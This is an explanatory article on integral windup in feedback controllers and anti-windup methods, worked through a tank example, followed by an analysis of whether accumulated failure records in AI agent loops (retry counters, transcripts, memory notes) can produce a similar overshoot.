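# Integral windup and anti-windup as a model for accumulated failure in AI agent loops

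## What is integral windup, and why does a blocked controller overshoot?

Integral windup is a fault of feedback controllers that keep a running total of past error. When the device the controller drives reaches its limit, or something outside stops it from having an effect, the error persists and the total keeps growing. Once the device can act again, the stored total is still part of the controller's output and drives the system past its target, sometimes far past it and for a long time. Control engineers have known about the problem since the days of pneumatic instruments and have standard remedies for it.

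Software agents built around language models also accumulate a record of past failures. When an agent tries a command, gets an error message and tries again, its input usually still contains the first message, and after ten failed attempts it contains ten. The agent may then behave like a wound-up controller, but this is a hypothesis and is easy to overstate. In the engineer's sense, overshooting means continuing to push after the obstacle has gone. An agent may repeat an old mistake or take drastic steps under pressure without doing this.

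### The loop and its running total

Suppose someone wants to keep a tank four-fifths full. That level is the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual level, and the setpoint minus the measurement is the error, e. The controller turns the error into a command, u, for an actuator, which here is the valve on the inflow pipe. The valve changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

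The simplest controller makes the command proportional to the error, u = Kp·e, where the gain Kp is a fixed number. It responds immediately but leaves a steady error. Holding a tank's level against a steady outflow requires a steady inflow, and a proportional controller produces that inflow only while there is an error. Adding a constant bias to the command removes the error at only one load. In a tank example from process-control consultant F. Greg Shinskey's *The power of external-reset feedback* (Control Global, 2006), a 50% bias gives zero error only when the outflow matches the inflow through a half-open valve.

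More gain shrinks the gap without closing it. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook, work out the error that remains in a sample process after the setpoint jumps by one unit. It is 0.5 with a gain of 1, 0.33 with a gain of 2 and 0.17 with a gain of 5, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. The usual cure is a second term:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫ e dt

The second term, integral action, is proportional to the running sum of past error. However small the error, the sum keeps changing as long as the error keeps its sign, and the valve moves with it. This removes any steady error. Suppose the loop has settled, with a constant command and a constant error. If that error were not zero, the integral would still be changing, so the command could not be constant. Åström and Murray point out that this argument holds even if the process is nonlinear and its parameters are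 unknown. It does require the process to have an equilibrium, an assumption that matters below.

Few industrial loops lack an integral term. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong Province, in which 94.4% of the controllers combined proportional and integral action. Another 3.7% were PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers, which add a third term for the rate at which the error changes.

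### When the command stops having an effect

A motor has a top speed, and a valve cannot be more than fully open. An actuator is saturated when a larger command has no more effect, either because the actuator is at its limit or because something blocks it. The sensor still takes readings and the controller still computes a command, but changes in the command no longer affect the tank, so engineers say the loop is open. Windup is the continued growth of the controller's sum of past errors while the error remains.

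Integral action keeps changing the command for as long as an error remains. This property is the source of both the guarantee of zero error and windup. The sum can settle if some feasible command would remove the error. Otherwise, the equilibrium that the proof assumed does not exist, and the sum never settles.

Åström and Murray simulate the effect with a car on cruise control that meets a 6° slope five seconds into the run. The throttle saturates. The engine has only slightly more torque than the slope requires, so the car regains speed slowly while the integral builds up. At 25 seconds the car is back at its set speed, but the commanded throttle is still above the limit. The real throttle therefore stays wide open, and the car runs past its set speed before settling at about 40 seconds.

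The controller does not ease off as the measurement nears the setpoint because the sum of errors keeps growing while the error is positive, however small. The sum falls only once the error turns negative, so it is largest just as the measurement reaches the setpoint. A proportional term shrinks with the error, but this makes little difference when the sum is large.

### Twenty steps without supply

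A tank small enough to calculate by hand shows how large the effect can get. Let y be the level as a fraction of full, u the valve opening between 0 and 1, and I the stored value. The controller is purely integral:

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) + 0.5·u(k)

I(k+1) = I(k) + 0.2·(0.8 − y(k))

u(k) = I(k), cut off at 0 below and at 1 above

In each step the level moves halfway towards the valve opening, so an opening of 0.8 holds a level of 0.8. The loop starts at rest there, with y, I and u all at 0.8. Then the water supply fails for 20 steps (steps 0 to 19). The valve still moves, but no water comes through it, so the term 0.5·u drops out of the first equation and the level halves at every step.

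| Step | Supply | Level y | Error | Store I | Valve u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | off | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | off | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | off | 0.100 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | off | 0.050 | 0.750 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 10 | off | 0.001 | 0.799 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| 20 | on | 0.000 | 0.800 | 3.68 | 1.00 |
| 21 | on | 0.500 | 0.300 | 3.84 | 1.00 |
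| 22 | on | 0.750 | 0.050 | 3.90 | 1.00 |
| 23 | on | 0.875 | −0.075 | 3.91 | 1.00 |
| 60 | on | 1.000 | −0.200 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| 97 | on | 1.000 | −0.200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98 | on | 1.000 | −0.200 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 107 | on | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The valve is fully open by step 3, so nothing the store gains after that can open it further. During the outage the error at step k is 0.8·(1 − 0.5^k), and the errors over the 20 steps add up to almost exactly 0.8·(20 − 2) = 14.4. The store adds 0.2 times this sum, or 2.88, to its starting value of 0.8 and reaches 3.68.

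When the water comes back, the store keeps growing at first because the tank is empty and the error is still positive. It peaks at 3.91 in step 23, the first step in which the level is above the target. The level then climbs towards 1, the most that a fully open valve can produce. The error therefore cannot fall below −0.2, so the store loses at most 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 a step. After n steps of restored supply, the store is at about 4.08 − 0.04n, where the extra 0.4 over 3.68 comes from the steps in which the tank refills. The valve starts to close when this value drops below 1, which takes 77 steps. The level falls back through the target at step 107, 84 steps after it first rose above it.

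Each extra step without water keeps the valve fully open for four more steps after the water returns, because the store gains 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 per step while the tank is empty and loses only 0.04 per step while it is overfull. For any outage longer than a few steps, the valve stays fully open for about 4N − 3 steps after an outage of N steps, which is 37 steps for an outage of 10 and 157 for an outage of 40.

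The gain of 0.2 cancels out of that ratio, leaving 0.8 divided by 0.2, the room below the target divided by the room above it. With the target at 0.5, each extra step of outage would add one step of overshoot, and with the target at 0.9 it would add nine. A system that runs close to its ceiling accumulates error quickly during an outage and works it off slowly, because its output can rise only slightly above the target.

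The length of the overshoot also follows from where the store starts and ends. It starts at 0.8 and must return there, because that is the opening that holds the level at 0.8. The errors over the whole episode must therefore add up to zero, so an equal excess has to cancel the shortfall, even though that excess doesn't help keep the tank at 0.8. The shortfall totals 15.55 and the excess can be at most 0.2 per step, so the overshoot must last at least about 78 steps.

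The example exaggerates only slightly by leaving out the proportional term. With Kp = 1 added, the valve would begin to close after 72 steps, five steps earlier. Lowering the integral gain helps about as little. IEEE's *Windup*, an overview of the subject, attributes the fault's severity to how long the saturation lasts, the integrator gain, and the ratio between the commanded and saturated outputs. In this tank, the gain affects the size of the store much more than the length of the overshoot. Halving it to 0.1 reduces the store at the end of the outage from 3.68 to 2.24, but the valve still stays wide open for 72 steps, because a lower gain also empties the store more slowly.

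Overshoot alone does not prove windup. A loop can also pass its target because its gains are high, and one tuning rule in *Feedback Systems* accepts a 4% overshoot with no saturation. Windup can be recognized by its dependence on history. The overshoot lasts longer after a long outage than after a short one, even though the tank, the setpoint and the restored supply are the same.

### From automatic reset to "reset windup"

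Industry adopted integral action to save operators from adjusting controllers by hand. On early proportional controllers, a screw acting on a spring set the bias, and whenever the load changed, someone had to turn the screw to bring the error back to zero. This was called manual reset. Shinskey credits "Doc" Mason of the Foxboro Company, an American instrument maker, with the 1929 idea of automating it by replacing the spring with a bellows connected to the controller's own output. According to Bennett's *Development of the PID Controller* (1993), Clesson Mason applied for the patent in September 1930, and Foxboro announced the controller that used the idea, the Stabilog, a year later.

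Bennett recounts that in 1922 Nicolas Minorsky analysed how a good helmsman steers a ship and derived a control law with the same three terms as a modern PID controller. Engineers who built temperature controllers had no common language with which to adopt his work. They called their device automatic reset, so the fault became known as reset windup. According to Control Global, the word "integral" became common only around 1970, and Wittenmark (1989) still used the older term in *Integrators, Nonlinearities and Antireset Windup for Different Control Structures*.

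Batch reactors were an early example of the problem. Operators filled the vessel cold with the temperature controller already on automatic, while a separate block valve held back the steam. By the time they opened the block valve, the reset bellows was at full supply pressure, so the steam control valve stayed wide open until the temperature had passed its setpoint. Shinskey adds that such an overshoot can ruin the product if the reaction itself gives off heat.

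Michael Brown, who specialises in control loops, describes nearly the same fault in Instrumentation.co.za's *Digital controllers* (2023), where an isolating valve upstream or downstream of the control valve is closed while the controller keeps running. In a pneumatic or analogue electronic controller, the accumulated integral could rise only as far as the air pressure or supply voltage allowed. In a computer it is a number that can grow almost without end unless the manufacturer provides a limit. Makers of analogue controllers knew windup well but often kept their methods for preventing it as trade secrets, according to *PID Control*, a chapter of Åström and Hägglund's textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006). Engineers then rediscovered the problem when they moved controllers into software.

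The same chapter lists large setpoint changes, large disturbances and equipment malfunctions among the causes of windup. Windup can also occur when several controllers share one valve, because the controllers not currently in charge of it keep summing an error they cannot affect. Even a slow actuator can cause windup. In one of Shinskey's simulations, a level loop with a slow valve remained stable after a 10% load change, but a 17% change made the valve fall so far behind its command that the loop went into growing oscillations. He reports a similar case from the start-up of a nuclear power plant, where a feedwater pump's speed responded much more slowly than its controller was tuned for.

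### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. In an agent loop, the model repeatedly chooses a tool call, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, and receives the result. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, builds the prompts and decides on retries. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software development agent, as a loop of this kind. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model reasons at each step, and the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is finished.

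At each step, the model has only the prompt to work from, and the prompt grows as the loop runs. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the Codex harness runs a command, captures its output, error messages and exit code (the number by which a program signals success or failure), and appends them to the conversation. If a proposed command is not approved, the refusal also goes back to the model. Codex does not rely on the server to remember earlier requests, so each new request carries the full history, and an error from the second step is still part of the input at the thirtieth.

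Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one model call can handle. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that this limit covers input and output together. An agent might use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn (between a user's message and the agent's reply), so it has to manage what stays in the window.

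An agent loop's failure record is everything it keeps about failed attempts, including transcript text, summaries, stored memories and counters. A retry repeats a failed step, sometimes without any new decision by the model. A reprompt is a new instruction that a person or the harness sends to the agent after a failed attempt, with the same wording as before or more urgent wording. Suppose an agent has to upload a file to a server that is down for ten minutes. By the end of the outage, its prompt may contain dozens of error messages and two or three increasingly urgent reprompts, and the harness may have a retry counter close to its limit. All of this remains after the server comes back unless something clears it.

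## How do clamping, conditional integration and back-calculation prevent it?

Anti-windup methods change what happens to the stored error while the actuator cannot respond. Controlguru, a process-control teaching site, warns that limiting the command alone is not enough. In the tank example, the valve never received a command above 1, but the stored error still grew to 3.91.

Designers can also keep the loop away from its limits. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that reserves about half of the actuator's capacity for the unexpected. Another precaution is to limit how far the setpoint may move. Both slow the loop, and neither would have helped the tank, where the supply failed.

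### Clamping

Clamping keeps the store between fixed bounds and measures nothing outside the controller:

I(k+1) = I(k) + Ki·e(k), cut off at I_min below and at I_max above

In the tank example, the natural bounds for the store are the valve's limits, 0 and 1. The store reaches 1.00 in step 3 and stays there for the rest of the outage. After the water returns in step 20, the valve starts to close in step 24, compared with step 98 without protection. The level peaks at 0.96 and is back at its target of 0.8 after 15 steps instead of 87. Lengthening the outage to 40 steps would not change the recovery, as it would with windup, because the store would again be at 1.00 when the outage ended.

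The overshoot to 0.96 has another cause, the controller's design and tuning. If the store had stayed throughout the outage at 0.8, the value required once the level has recovered, the level would still have peaked at 0.96 with the same clamp. An empty tank is a large error, and a purely integral controller can respond only by adding to its store, which it then has to remove. Adding a proportional term with a gain of 1 lowers the peak to 0.90 under the same clamp.

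Bounds that are too tight bring back the steady error that integral action is meant to remove. With an upper bound of 0.7, the valve could never open further than that, and the level would settle 0.1 below target. A proportional gain of 1 would only halve that error. Sarhadi gives 50–80% of the actuator's capacity as a typical allowance for the integral term. In this tank 80% would be just enough, so any lasting drop in water pressure would leave a shortfall that the controller could not correct. If the bounds are too loose, the store can still wind up until it reaches them. With an upper bound of 2, the valve would stay fully open for about 30 steps after the water returned.

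The names of these methods vary. Sarhadi calls this one integrator clipping, while *PID Control* uses "integrator clamping" for the next method, which freezes the integral.

### Conditional integration

Conditional integration adds up error only while some test holds and otherwise leaves the store as it is. The choice of test decides whether the method works. Common tests freeze the store in these situations:

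- the error is larger than some threshold;
- the output is saturated, so the requested command v differs from the delivered command u;
- the output is saturated and the error would push it further past the limit.

If the controller freezes the store whenever the output is saturated, regardless of the error's sign, the valve sticks wide open until someone resets the store. The store reaches exactly 1.00 in step 3, which does not yet count as saturated, so it rises to 1.14 in step 4 and then freezes. When the water returns, the level climbs to 1 and the error becomes negative. That error would lower the store, but the output is still saturated, so the store stays at 1.14. Engineers call this integrator lock. A new setpoint would not release the loop, because in this controller the setpoint acts only through the error, which is no longer being added to the store.

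A threshold on the error can also lock the loop. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the water pressure permanently drops by a fifth. A fully open valve could still hold the level at 0.8, but the error passes 0.1 after two steps, which freezes the store at 0.82, and the level settles at about 0.65. *PID Control* warns of both cases, and LTH's *Handin 4*, a control exercise from Lund University, asks students to build a counterexample of this kind.

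Also checking the direction of the error removes the lock caused by saturation. At the upper limit, the controller ignores positive errors but still integrates negative ones, so the store can always move back towards the working range. In the tank, the store again freezes at 1.14, but it starts to fall as soon as the level passes the target. The level peaks just below 1 and is back at target 18 steps after the supply returns. The store freezes 0.14 higher than with clamping because the test detects saturation one step late. If the test also counted a command exactly at the limit as saturated, this run would be identical to the clamping run.

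Conditional integration does much better when a proportional term brings the output to its limit early. With a proportional gain of 1, the tank's output saturates in step 1, before the store has moved from 0.8. The store stays there throughout the outage, and the level peaks at about 0.805. This near-perfect recovery depends on 0.8 still being the right opening after the outage. Shinskey, in Control Global, objects to merely stopping integration because the frozen value gradually loses its relation to the load.

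### Back-calculation

Back-calculation corrects the store continuously, in proportion to the gap between the command requested and the command delivered:

dI/dt = Ki·e + (u − v)/Tt

Here v is the requested command, u the delivered command, and Tt the tracking time, which sets how fast the correction works. While the actuator can follow, u equals v and the added term is zero. During saturation at the upper limit, u − v is negative and pulls the store down while the error pushes it up. The two balance when

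v − u = Tt·Ki·e

The tank's controller computes u by limiting v to the valve's known range, 0 to 1. With Tt = 2 steps and an error of 0.8, the gap between v and u settles at 2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32, so the store levels off at 1.32 however long the outage lasts.

That is more than the 1.14 in the conditional case, yet the overshoot is smaller. Half of the excess is removed in each step, before new error is added, so the store is already falling while the tank refills. The valve starts to close in step 25, the level peaks at 0.98, and it is back at target 16 steps after the water returns. Teaching material from Toronto Metropolitan University explains that the correction effectively turns the integrator into a first-order lag during saturation, so past errors gradually lose weight instead of continuing to count in full.

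| Protection (purely integral controller) | Store when water returns | Peak level | Steps until back at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Clamped to 0–1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 15 |
| Frozen whenever saturated | 1.14 | 1.00 | never |
| Frozen when saturated and error pushes further | 1.14 | 1.00 | 18 |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 2 steps | 1.32 | 0.98 | 16 |

### How long should the tracking time be?

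A very long tracking time gives almost no protection. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, note that the ordinary integrator returns as the constant goes to infinity. A very short one removes the whole excess at once, which sounds ideal but can go wrong when the controller has a proportional term. The requested command is then v = Kp·e + I, and the balance above puts the store at

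I = u_lim + Kp·e·(Tt/Ti − 1)

where u_lim is the actuator's limit and Ti = Kp/Ki is the integral time. With Tt equal to Ti, the store rests exactly at the limit, as it would under a clamp. With a shorter Tt, the correction pushes the store below the limit to make room for the proportional term, and it can push too far.

In the tank with a proportional gain of 1, the integral time is 5 steps. A tracking time of 5 leaves the store at 1.00, and the level peaks at 0.90. A tracking time of 3.75 leaves the store at 0.8, and the level peaks at 0.82. A tracking time of 2 leaves the store at 0.52. The level does not overshoot, but it takes 23 steps to come within 0.01 of the target because the controller has to rebuild the missing 0.28.

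Noise is another reason not to make the correction too fast. In an exercise from Calerga's interactive teaching module *PID Windup*, a short measurement error drives a controller with derivative action into saturation. If Tt is too small, the error resets the integral and a large transient follows. *PID Control* therefore recommends a value between the derivative time Td and the integral time Ti, such as √(Ti·Td). For controllers without a derivative term, the usual rule is Tt = Ti.

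In *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (2026), Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues tested that rule in simulations of proportional-integral controllers on processes with a single lag and a delay. They searched for the tracking time that minimised the accumulated absolute error after a temporary load disturbance, the case closest to the tank's outage. The best value was always shorter than Ti. When only a small part of the required control action lay beyond the limit, the best choice was to remove the excess immediately. In one example with a short disturbance and moderate saturation, the tuned value gave 38% less accumulated error than Tt = Ti.

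Setpoint changes gave a different ranking. For a process with little delay and an aggressive controller, Tt = Ti was the best of the methods compared, and immediate correction gave up to 65% more error. When the delay was as long as the process's own time constant, the other applicable methods beat Tt = Ti by up to 7%. At high saturation, when the setpoint was out of reach for a while, a badly chosen method could give 15 times the error of the best one. Caparroz and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. The tank example supports this, since adding a proportional term alone changed the ranking.

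### A heating system left on overnight

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) simulates windup in a building. The heating plant shuts down from 22:00 to 06:00, but the controller stays active with its setpoint at 21 °C. For eight hours it measures a room that is too cold and adds up the error. The modelled room has a time constant of 90 minutes and a delay of 3 minutes.

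Without protection, the valve stays fully open after the restart. The room overshoots by more than 6 K and does not recover before the simulation ends. With back-calculation and Tt = Ti, the overshoot is under 0.5 K. Switching the controller off together with the plant gives nearly the same curve. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues review field guidance that favors switching off and also mentions using only the proportional term for a while after start-up.

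Switching off works so well here because someone knows the schedule. If the boiler failed without warning, the controller would keep running, and the protection would have to come from the valve's limit, as in the tank example.

### Feeding back what the actuator delivered

Some controllers build the integral from the delivered command in the first place. Shinskey favours this arrangement, which engineers call external reset feedback. The controller sends u through a lag with time constant Ti and uses the result as its store:

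Ti·dI/dt = u − I

Since v = Kp·e + I, the right-hand side equals Kp·e + (u − v). Dividing by Ti gives the back-calculation formula with Tt = Ti. If u is the actuator's measured position, the integral term moves only as fast as the actuator does. In Shinskey's simulations of a level loop with a slow valve, this feedback prevented the growing oscillations without any change to the controller's gains. When several controllers share one valve, each receives the command actually sent to the valve, so the idle controllers stay up to date.

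Early machines did something similar mechanically. *PID Control* describes loops in which a motor drove the valve directly and the valve's position was the running sum, so integration stopped when the valve reached the end of its travel.

Integrator resetting overwrites the integrator's stored value with a chosen one, although Sarhadi also uses the name for back-calculation. Shinskey's remedy for the overheated batch reactors was a switch of this kind. Once the output passes its limit, the switch replaces the feedback signal with a preload close to the load expected after start-up. The temperature rises to its setpoint too slowly if the preload is too low and overshoots if it is too high, and a preload of 100% would give no protection.

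Bumpless transfer prevents a related problem, the jump in output when an operator switches a controller from manual to automatic. In the procedure that Controlguru describes, the controller sets its sum of errors to zero, its setpoint to the current measurement and its bias to the current output. It therefore starts with no current or accumulated error, and the valve does not move at the moment of switching. A controller that has been off overnight also needs a starting value, which can come from this procedure or from a preload.

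### A known limit or a measurement

All these methods need information about what the actuator can do. Clamping needs sensible bounds, conditional integration has to detect saturation, and back-calculation has to know how far the controller's output exceeds the actuator's limit. ndcbe's *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, a page of course notes, lists two remedies: limits on the manipulated variable (here, the valve opening) and field measurements of it. The controller wastes capacity if the assumed limit is too low, and some windup returns if it is too high.

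Knowing a limit is not equivalent to having a measurement. In the tank example, the 0–1 limits describe the valve, which was working normally when the water failed. For the first three steps of the outage, the controller's own signals showed no saturation. The methods then stopped the store near 1 because the valve had reached its upper limit. If the valve had been oversized, with an upper limit of 10, clamping at that limit would have changed nothing in a 20-step outage.

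A flow meter on the inflow pipe would detect the failure at once. Suppose back-calculation with Tt = 2 sets u to the valve opening that would normally produce the measured inflow. During the outage u is 0, and the store falls from 0.8 to 0.32. When the water returns, the level peaks at 0.84, compared with 0.98 when the controller uses only the valve's limits. However, the level first reaches the target in step 28 instead of step 23.

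Measuring the actuator's output lets back-calculation handle limits on speed as well as range. Sarhadi simulated the heading control of an autonomous underwater vehicle whose rudder could turn no further than 20° and no faster than 30° per second. Controllers without anti-windup protection became unstable. He then fed the full difference between the rudder's input and output back through a single gain, which accounted for both limits. The two controllers he modified this way tracked the heading about as well as model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises future commands using a model of the vehicle.

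### What can be proved about stability?

The balance formula for back-calculation shows that the store stops growing for a given error, but not that the whole loop settles. One way to prove that the loop settles is to use the small-gain theorem, as Johansson does in lecture slides from KTH. The proof separates the saturation from the rest of the loop. A saturating actuator never amplifies deviations from a working point inside its limits. If the rest of the loop is stable and has a gain below 1 at every frequency, any deviation must die out as it travels around the loop.

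The tank with back-calculation and Tt = 2 passes this test. The largest amplification at any frequency, from the delivered valve opening to the requested one, is about 0.69, so with the water on, the level returns to 0.8 from any starting point. Without protection, the integrator amplifies constant signals without bound, and the tank fails the test. It still settles eventually, so failing the test does not prove instability. If the result is unsatisfactory, Johansson advises redesigning the controller to use less control action.

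Later work extended the correction from the integral to all of a controller's internal states, keeping them consistent with the delivered command. This matters because filters and other slow elements can wind up too. Caparroz and colleagues trace this general form of back-calculation to Hanus and co-authors in 1987 and Kothare and co-authors in 1994, among others. It needs no tracking time, but it requires the inverse of the controller's dynamics, which can be hard to compute reliably.

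According to Sarhadi, the modern methods, mostly developed since 2000, have formal stability proofs, but many of them apply only to processes that are stable without control. A physical reason for such conditions is that a limited actuator cannot always bring an unstable process back. If a process doubles its deviation in every step and the actuator can change it by at most 1, then from a deviation of 1.5 the best possible command still leaves 2 after one step and 3 after the next, however the controller handles the stored error. The underwater vehicle is a milder case, since its heading neither returns by itself nor runs away. It still fails the usual conditions for the modern methods, so the evidence that the simpler corrections work there comes from simulation.

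## What in an agent loop could wind up?

A controller winds up because it stores past error, uses it to compute its command, and drives an actuator that can stop responding. An agent loop has a counterpart to each of these, though some fit better than others.

| Part | Tank | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Level of 0.8 | Finished task, such as an uploaded file |
| Error | Gap between setpoint and level | Failed attempt, or number of failing tests |
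| Store | Running sum of errors | Failure record |
| Output | Valve opening | Next action: how many attempts, how many workers, how drastic a command |
| Saturation | Valve fully open, or no water | Cap on workers, rate limit, server down, missing permission |
| Overshoot | Level above 0.8 | Extra or more drastic actions after the obstacle has gone |

The last row is a loose fit, because an upload can't overshoot the way the water level in a tank can. In most agent tasks, the excess would show up as wasted effort and side effects, such as duplicate uploads or needless deletions.

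Writers disagree about which part of a control loop the language model corresponds to. Mistele (2026), in *Loop Engineering from First Principles*, treats a coding agent as the actuator and the codebase as the system it acts on. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, treats the model as the plant, the system being controlled. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the harness as the controller and the model as an open-loop part inside it. For windup, these labels matter less than where failures accumulate and how the accumulated record changes the next action. Failures can accumulate in numbers the harness stores, in the transcript, or in memory that lasts between sessions.

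### Numbers kept by the harness

A harness may keep a number such as a retry count, a budget, a count of parallel workers, or an urgency level that determines the wording of the next reprompt. If a fixed rule turns that number into an action, it can wind up in the literal sense, and anyone with the code can calculate the windup without knowing how a language model behaves.

In a constructed example, a harness has one file to upload each round and sends out workers, each a separate copy of the agent, to do it. The harness keeps a level that starts at one, rises by one after a failed round, and falls by one after a successful round, but never below one. The level sets the number of workers, up to four. Then the server goes down for twelve rounds.

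During the outage, the harness runs one worker in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and four in each of the remaining nine, while the level climbs to 13. When the server returns, one worker per round would be enough, but the harness runs four for ten successful rounds, then three for one round and two for another. It uses 45 worker-runs to complete twelve uploads before the level is back to one. If the level were capped at four, it would be back to one after three rounds and 9 worker-runs, and the same twelve uploads would take 18 worker-runs. An outage twice as long would raise the 45 to 93 and leave the 9 unchanged.

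The excess depends on how slowly the level comes down. If each success halved the level, rounding down, the harness would use 11 worker-runs before the level reached one. If the first success reset it to one, the harness would use 4. An urgency level that rises and falls by one would follow the same pattern as the number of workers, so the harness would use its most urgent wording for ten rounds after the server came back. Whether that wording would change what the agent does depends on the model.

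The level also needs the floor at one. Without it, 20 successes in a row would take the level to −19, and the harness would then need 21 failures before it started a second worker. *SPPID* (2026) addresses this downward windup in constrained optimisation, where an integrator that tracks constraint violations drifts down without limit while the constraint is comfortably satisfied. Its remedy is to stop the controller's output from going below zero and feed the limited output back into the integrator.

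Some published agent designs do contain error sums. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, uses one to decide when a model should rewrite an agent's instructions:

A(t) = α·A(t−1) + e(t)

Here e is the latest error, which is never negative, and α makes old errors fade. When A reaches a threshold, the harness calls the editing model. In a classification task with 10% of the feedback corrupted, this gate reached 89.7% accuracy with an average of 10 editing calls, while a gate that reacted to every reported error reached 90.2% with 20. Accumulating error is therefore useful because it filters out noise. Xu's sum has little room to wind up because any attempted edit resets it to zero, so it triggers only one edit however high it has climbed.

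*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) leaves more room for windup. It applies a PID controller that measures a visitor's resistance in a conversation, and relies on the error sum to grow until it forces a stuck conversation to change. In its worked example, the error at turn 4 is −0.34 and the sum is −1.46. With gains of 1.0 and 0.2, the proportional term is −0.340 and the integral term is −0.292. If the resistance stayed constant, the integral term would be larger than the proportional term at the next turn and four times as large by turn 20.

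That growth is useful as long as a stronger correction can still move the visitor; otherwise it is windup. The design limits the instruction it derives from the controller's output, but that doesn't stop the sum from growing. By turn 20 the sum would be −6.90, and if the resistance then settled 0.1 below its target, cancelling the sum would take 69 turns.

Windup does less damage in a short run. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) uses a similar sum to regulate how critically an auditor questions a model's reasoning. Its proof that the correction stays bounded relies on a maximum number of rounds, which is five in the experiments.

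Other counters make the loop do less as failures accumulate. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the loop adds the reason for each rejected proposal to a history and reprompts the model. If a fixed budget runs out, an engineered safety fallback takes over. A harness that doubles its wait after every failure also retries less often. If the first wait is one second, one retry comes at 511 seconds and the next at 1,023. If the server came back at 600 seconds, the loop would stay idle for another seven minutes. The past failures would still be affecting the loop, but by delaying its recovery rather than causing overshoot.

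### The transcript

Transcripts can grow unintentionally. *ADR-107* (2026), a design record from the software company Netresearch, describes a tool loop with no limit on the length of its transcript. Wu Long's *Five Hundred Copies of the Same Message in Your Agent's Brain* describes a bug in which an agent framework added the user's message to the context again at every retry. After prolonged rate limiting, the context held more than 500 copies. The context window limits this growth, much as the air supply did in a pneumatic controller.

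A long transcript is certain to make an agent more expensive to run. In *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents*, Pan points out that many agent frameworks replay the whole history when they retry a step. He estimates that a three-step agent in which 20% of the steps fail uses 1.7 to 1.9 times the tokens of one without failures, although it makes only 1.25 times as many calls. Twelve error messages of 500 tokens each add 6,000 tokens to every later call until something removes them, even if the obstacle that caused them is gone. But the added expense doesn't push the agent toward any particular action.

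The messages may also push the agent's actions, but this is only a hypothesis, because no fixed rule connects twelve error messages to the next action. The model reads them and may try harder, repeat itself, change its approach or give up. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the term "history error accumulation" for cases in which an agent's uncorrected early mistakes compound. Mistakes can compound this way without any outside obstacle.

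Sharma's work suggests that a controller's number can recover while the transcript still affects the model's replies. Gubernaut is a controller that prompts a model to stay calm when a user is hostile. It keeps a number called arousal, which rises with hostility, falls by a constant amount each turn, and stays within fixed bounds. The first version counted the intensity of a message without regard to its tone, so arousal kept rising when the user apologised. After Sharma corrected this, arousal fell as intended, but the model's replies did not recover. He had to add an instruction, active for a fixed number of turns, that the tension was over.

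Resetting the number had evidently not undone the conversation's effect on the model. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single-author company preprint that withholds the controller's constants, and it concerns hostility, not failed attempts. Still, it shows why a test should examine the two stores separately.

### Memory between sessions

Some loops also write notes for later sessions. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a file, commonly named AGENTS.md, where a loop can add lessons after each task for all future agents to read. Mistele's loops load a feedback file on every run and update it when a reviewer comments. He keeps the file under version control so the team can see how the instructions have changed and undo a bad change.

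Such notes can outlast an obstacle. Suppose the upload agent writes during the outage that the server loses files and that every file should be uploaded three times. Every later session might follow that note long after the repair. The note would then be a stale belief, but one failure could produce the same note as twelve. It would count as windup only if more failures produced more notes, or stronger ones, and these produced more excess.

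A harness can clear one store and leave the others. According to *The Coming Loop*, when an attempt ends without finishing the task, the harness may continue the session, inject another message, start a fresh session with modified context or send the task to another machine. Continuing the session keeps the transcript, and injecting a message lengthens it. A fresh session can drop the transcript but leave the worker level and the notes. Even restarting the program may not clear the harness's own state. Wu Long reports a related bug in which a framework switched between models once a second while all its accounts were in a cooldown period, and kept doing so after restarts. He recommends resetting the counters on restart.

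### Four conditions for windup

For any of these stores, calling the result windup requires all four of the following conditions.

| Condition | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. The store grows with failure | The record is no larger or stronger after twelve failures than after three |
| 2. More effort has stopped having more effect | Extra attempts or workers during the supposed blockage do improve the result |
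| 3. The store pushes later action further in the same direction | In an otherwise identical situation, a longer record leaves the next action unchanged, or leads the agent to stop or change course |
| 4. The push outlasts the obstacle | Once attempts can succeed again, behaviour returns to normal at once, however long the outage lasted |

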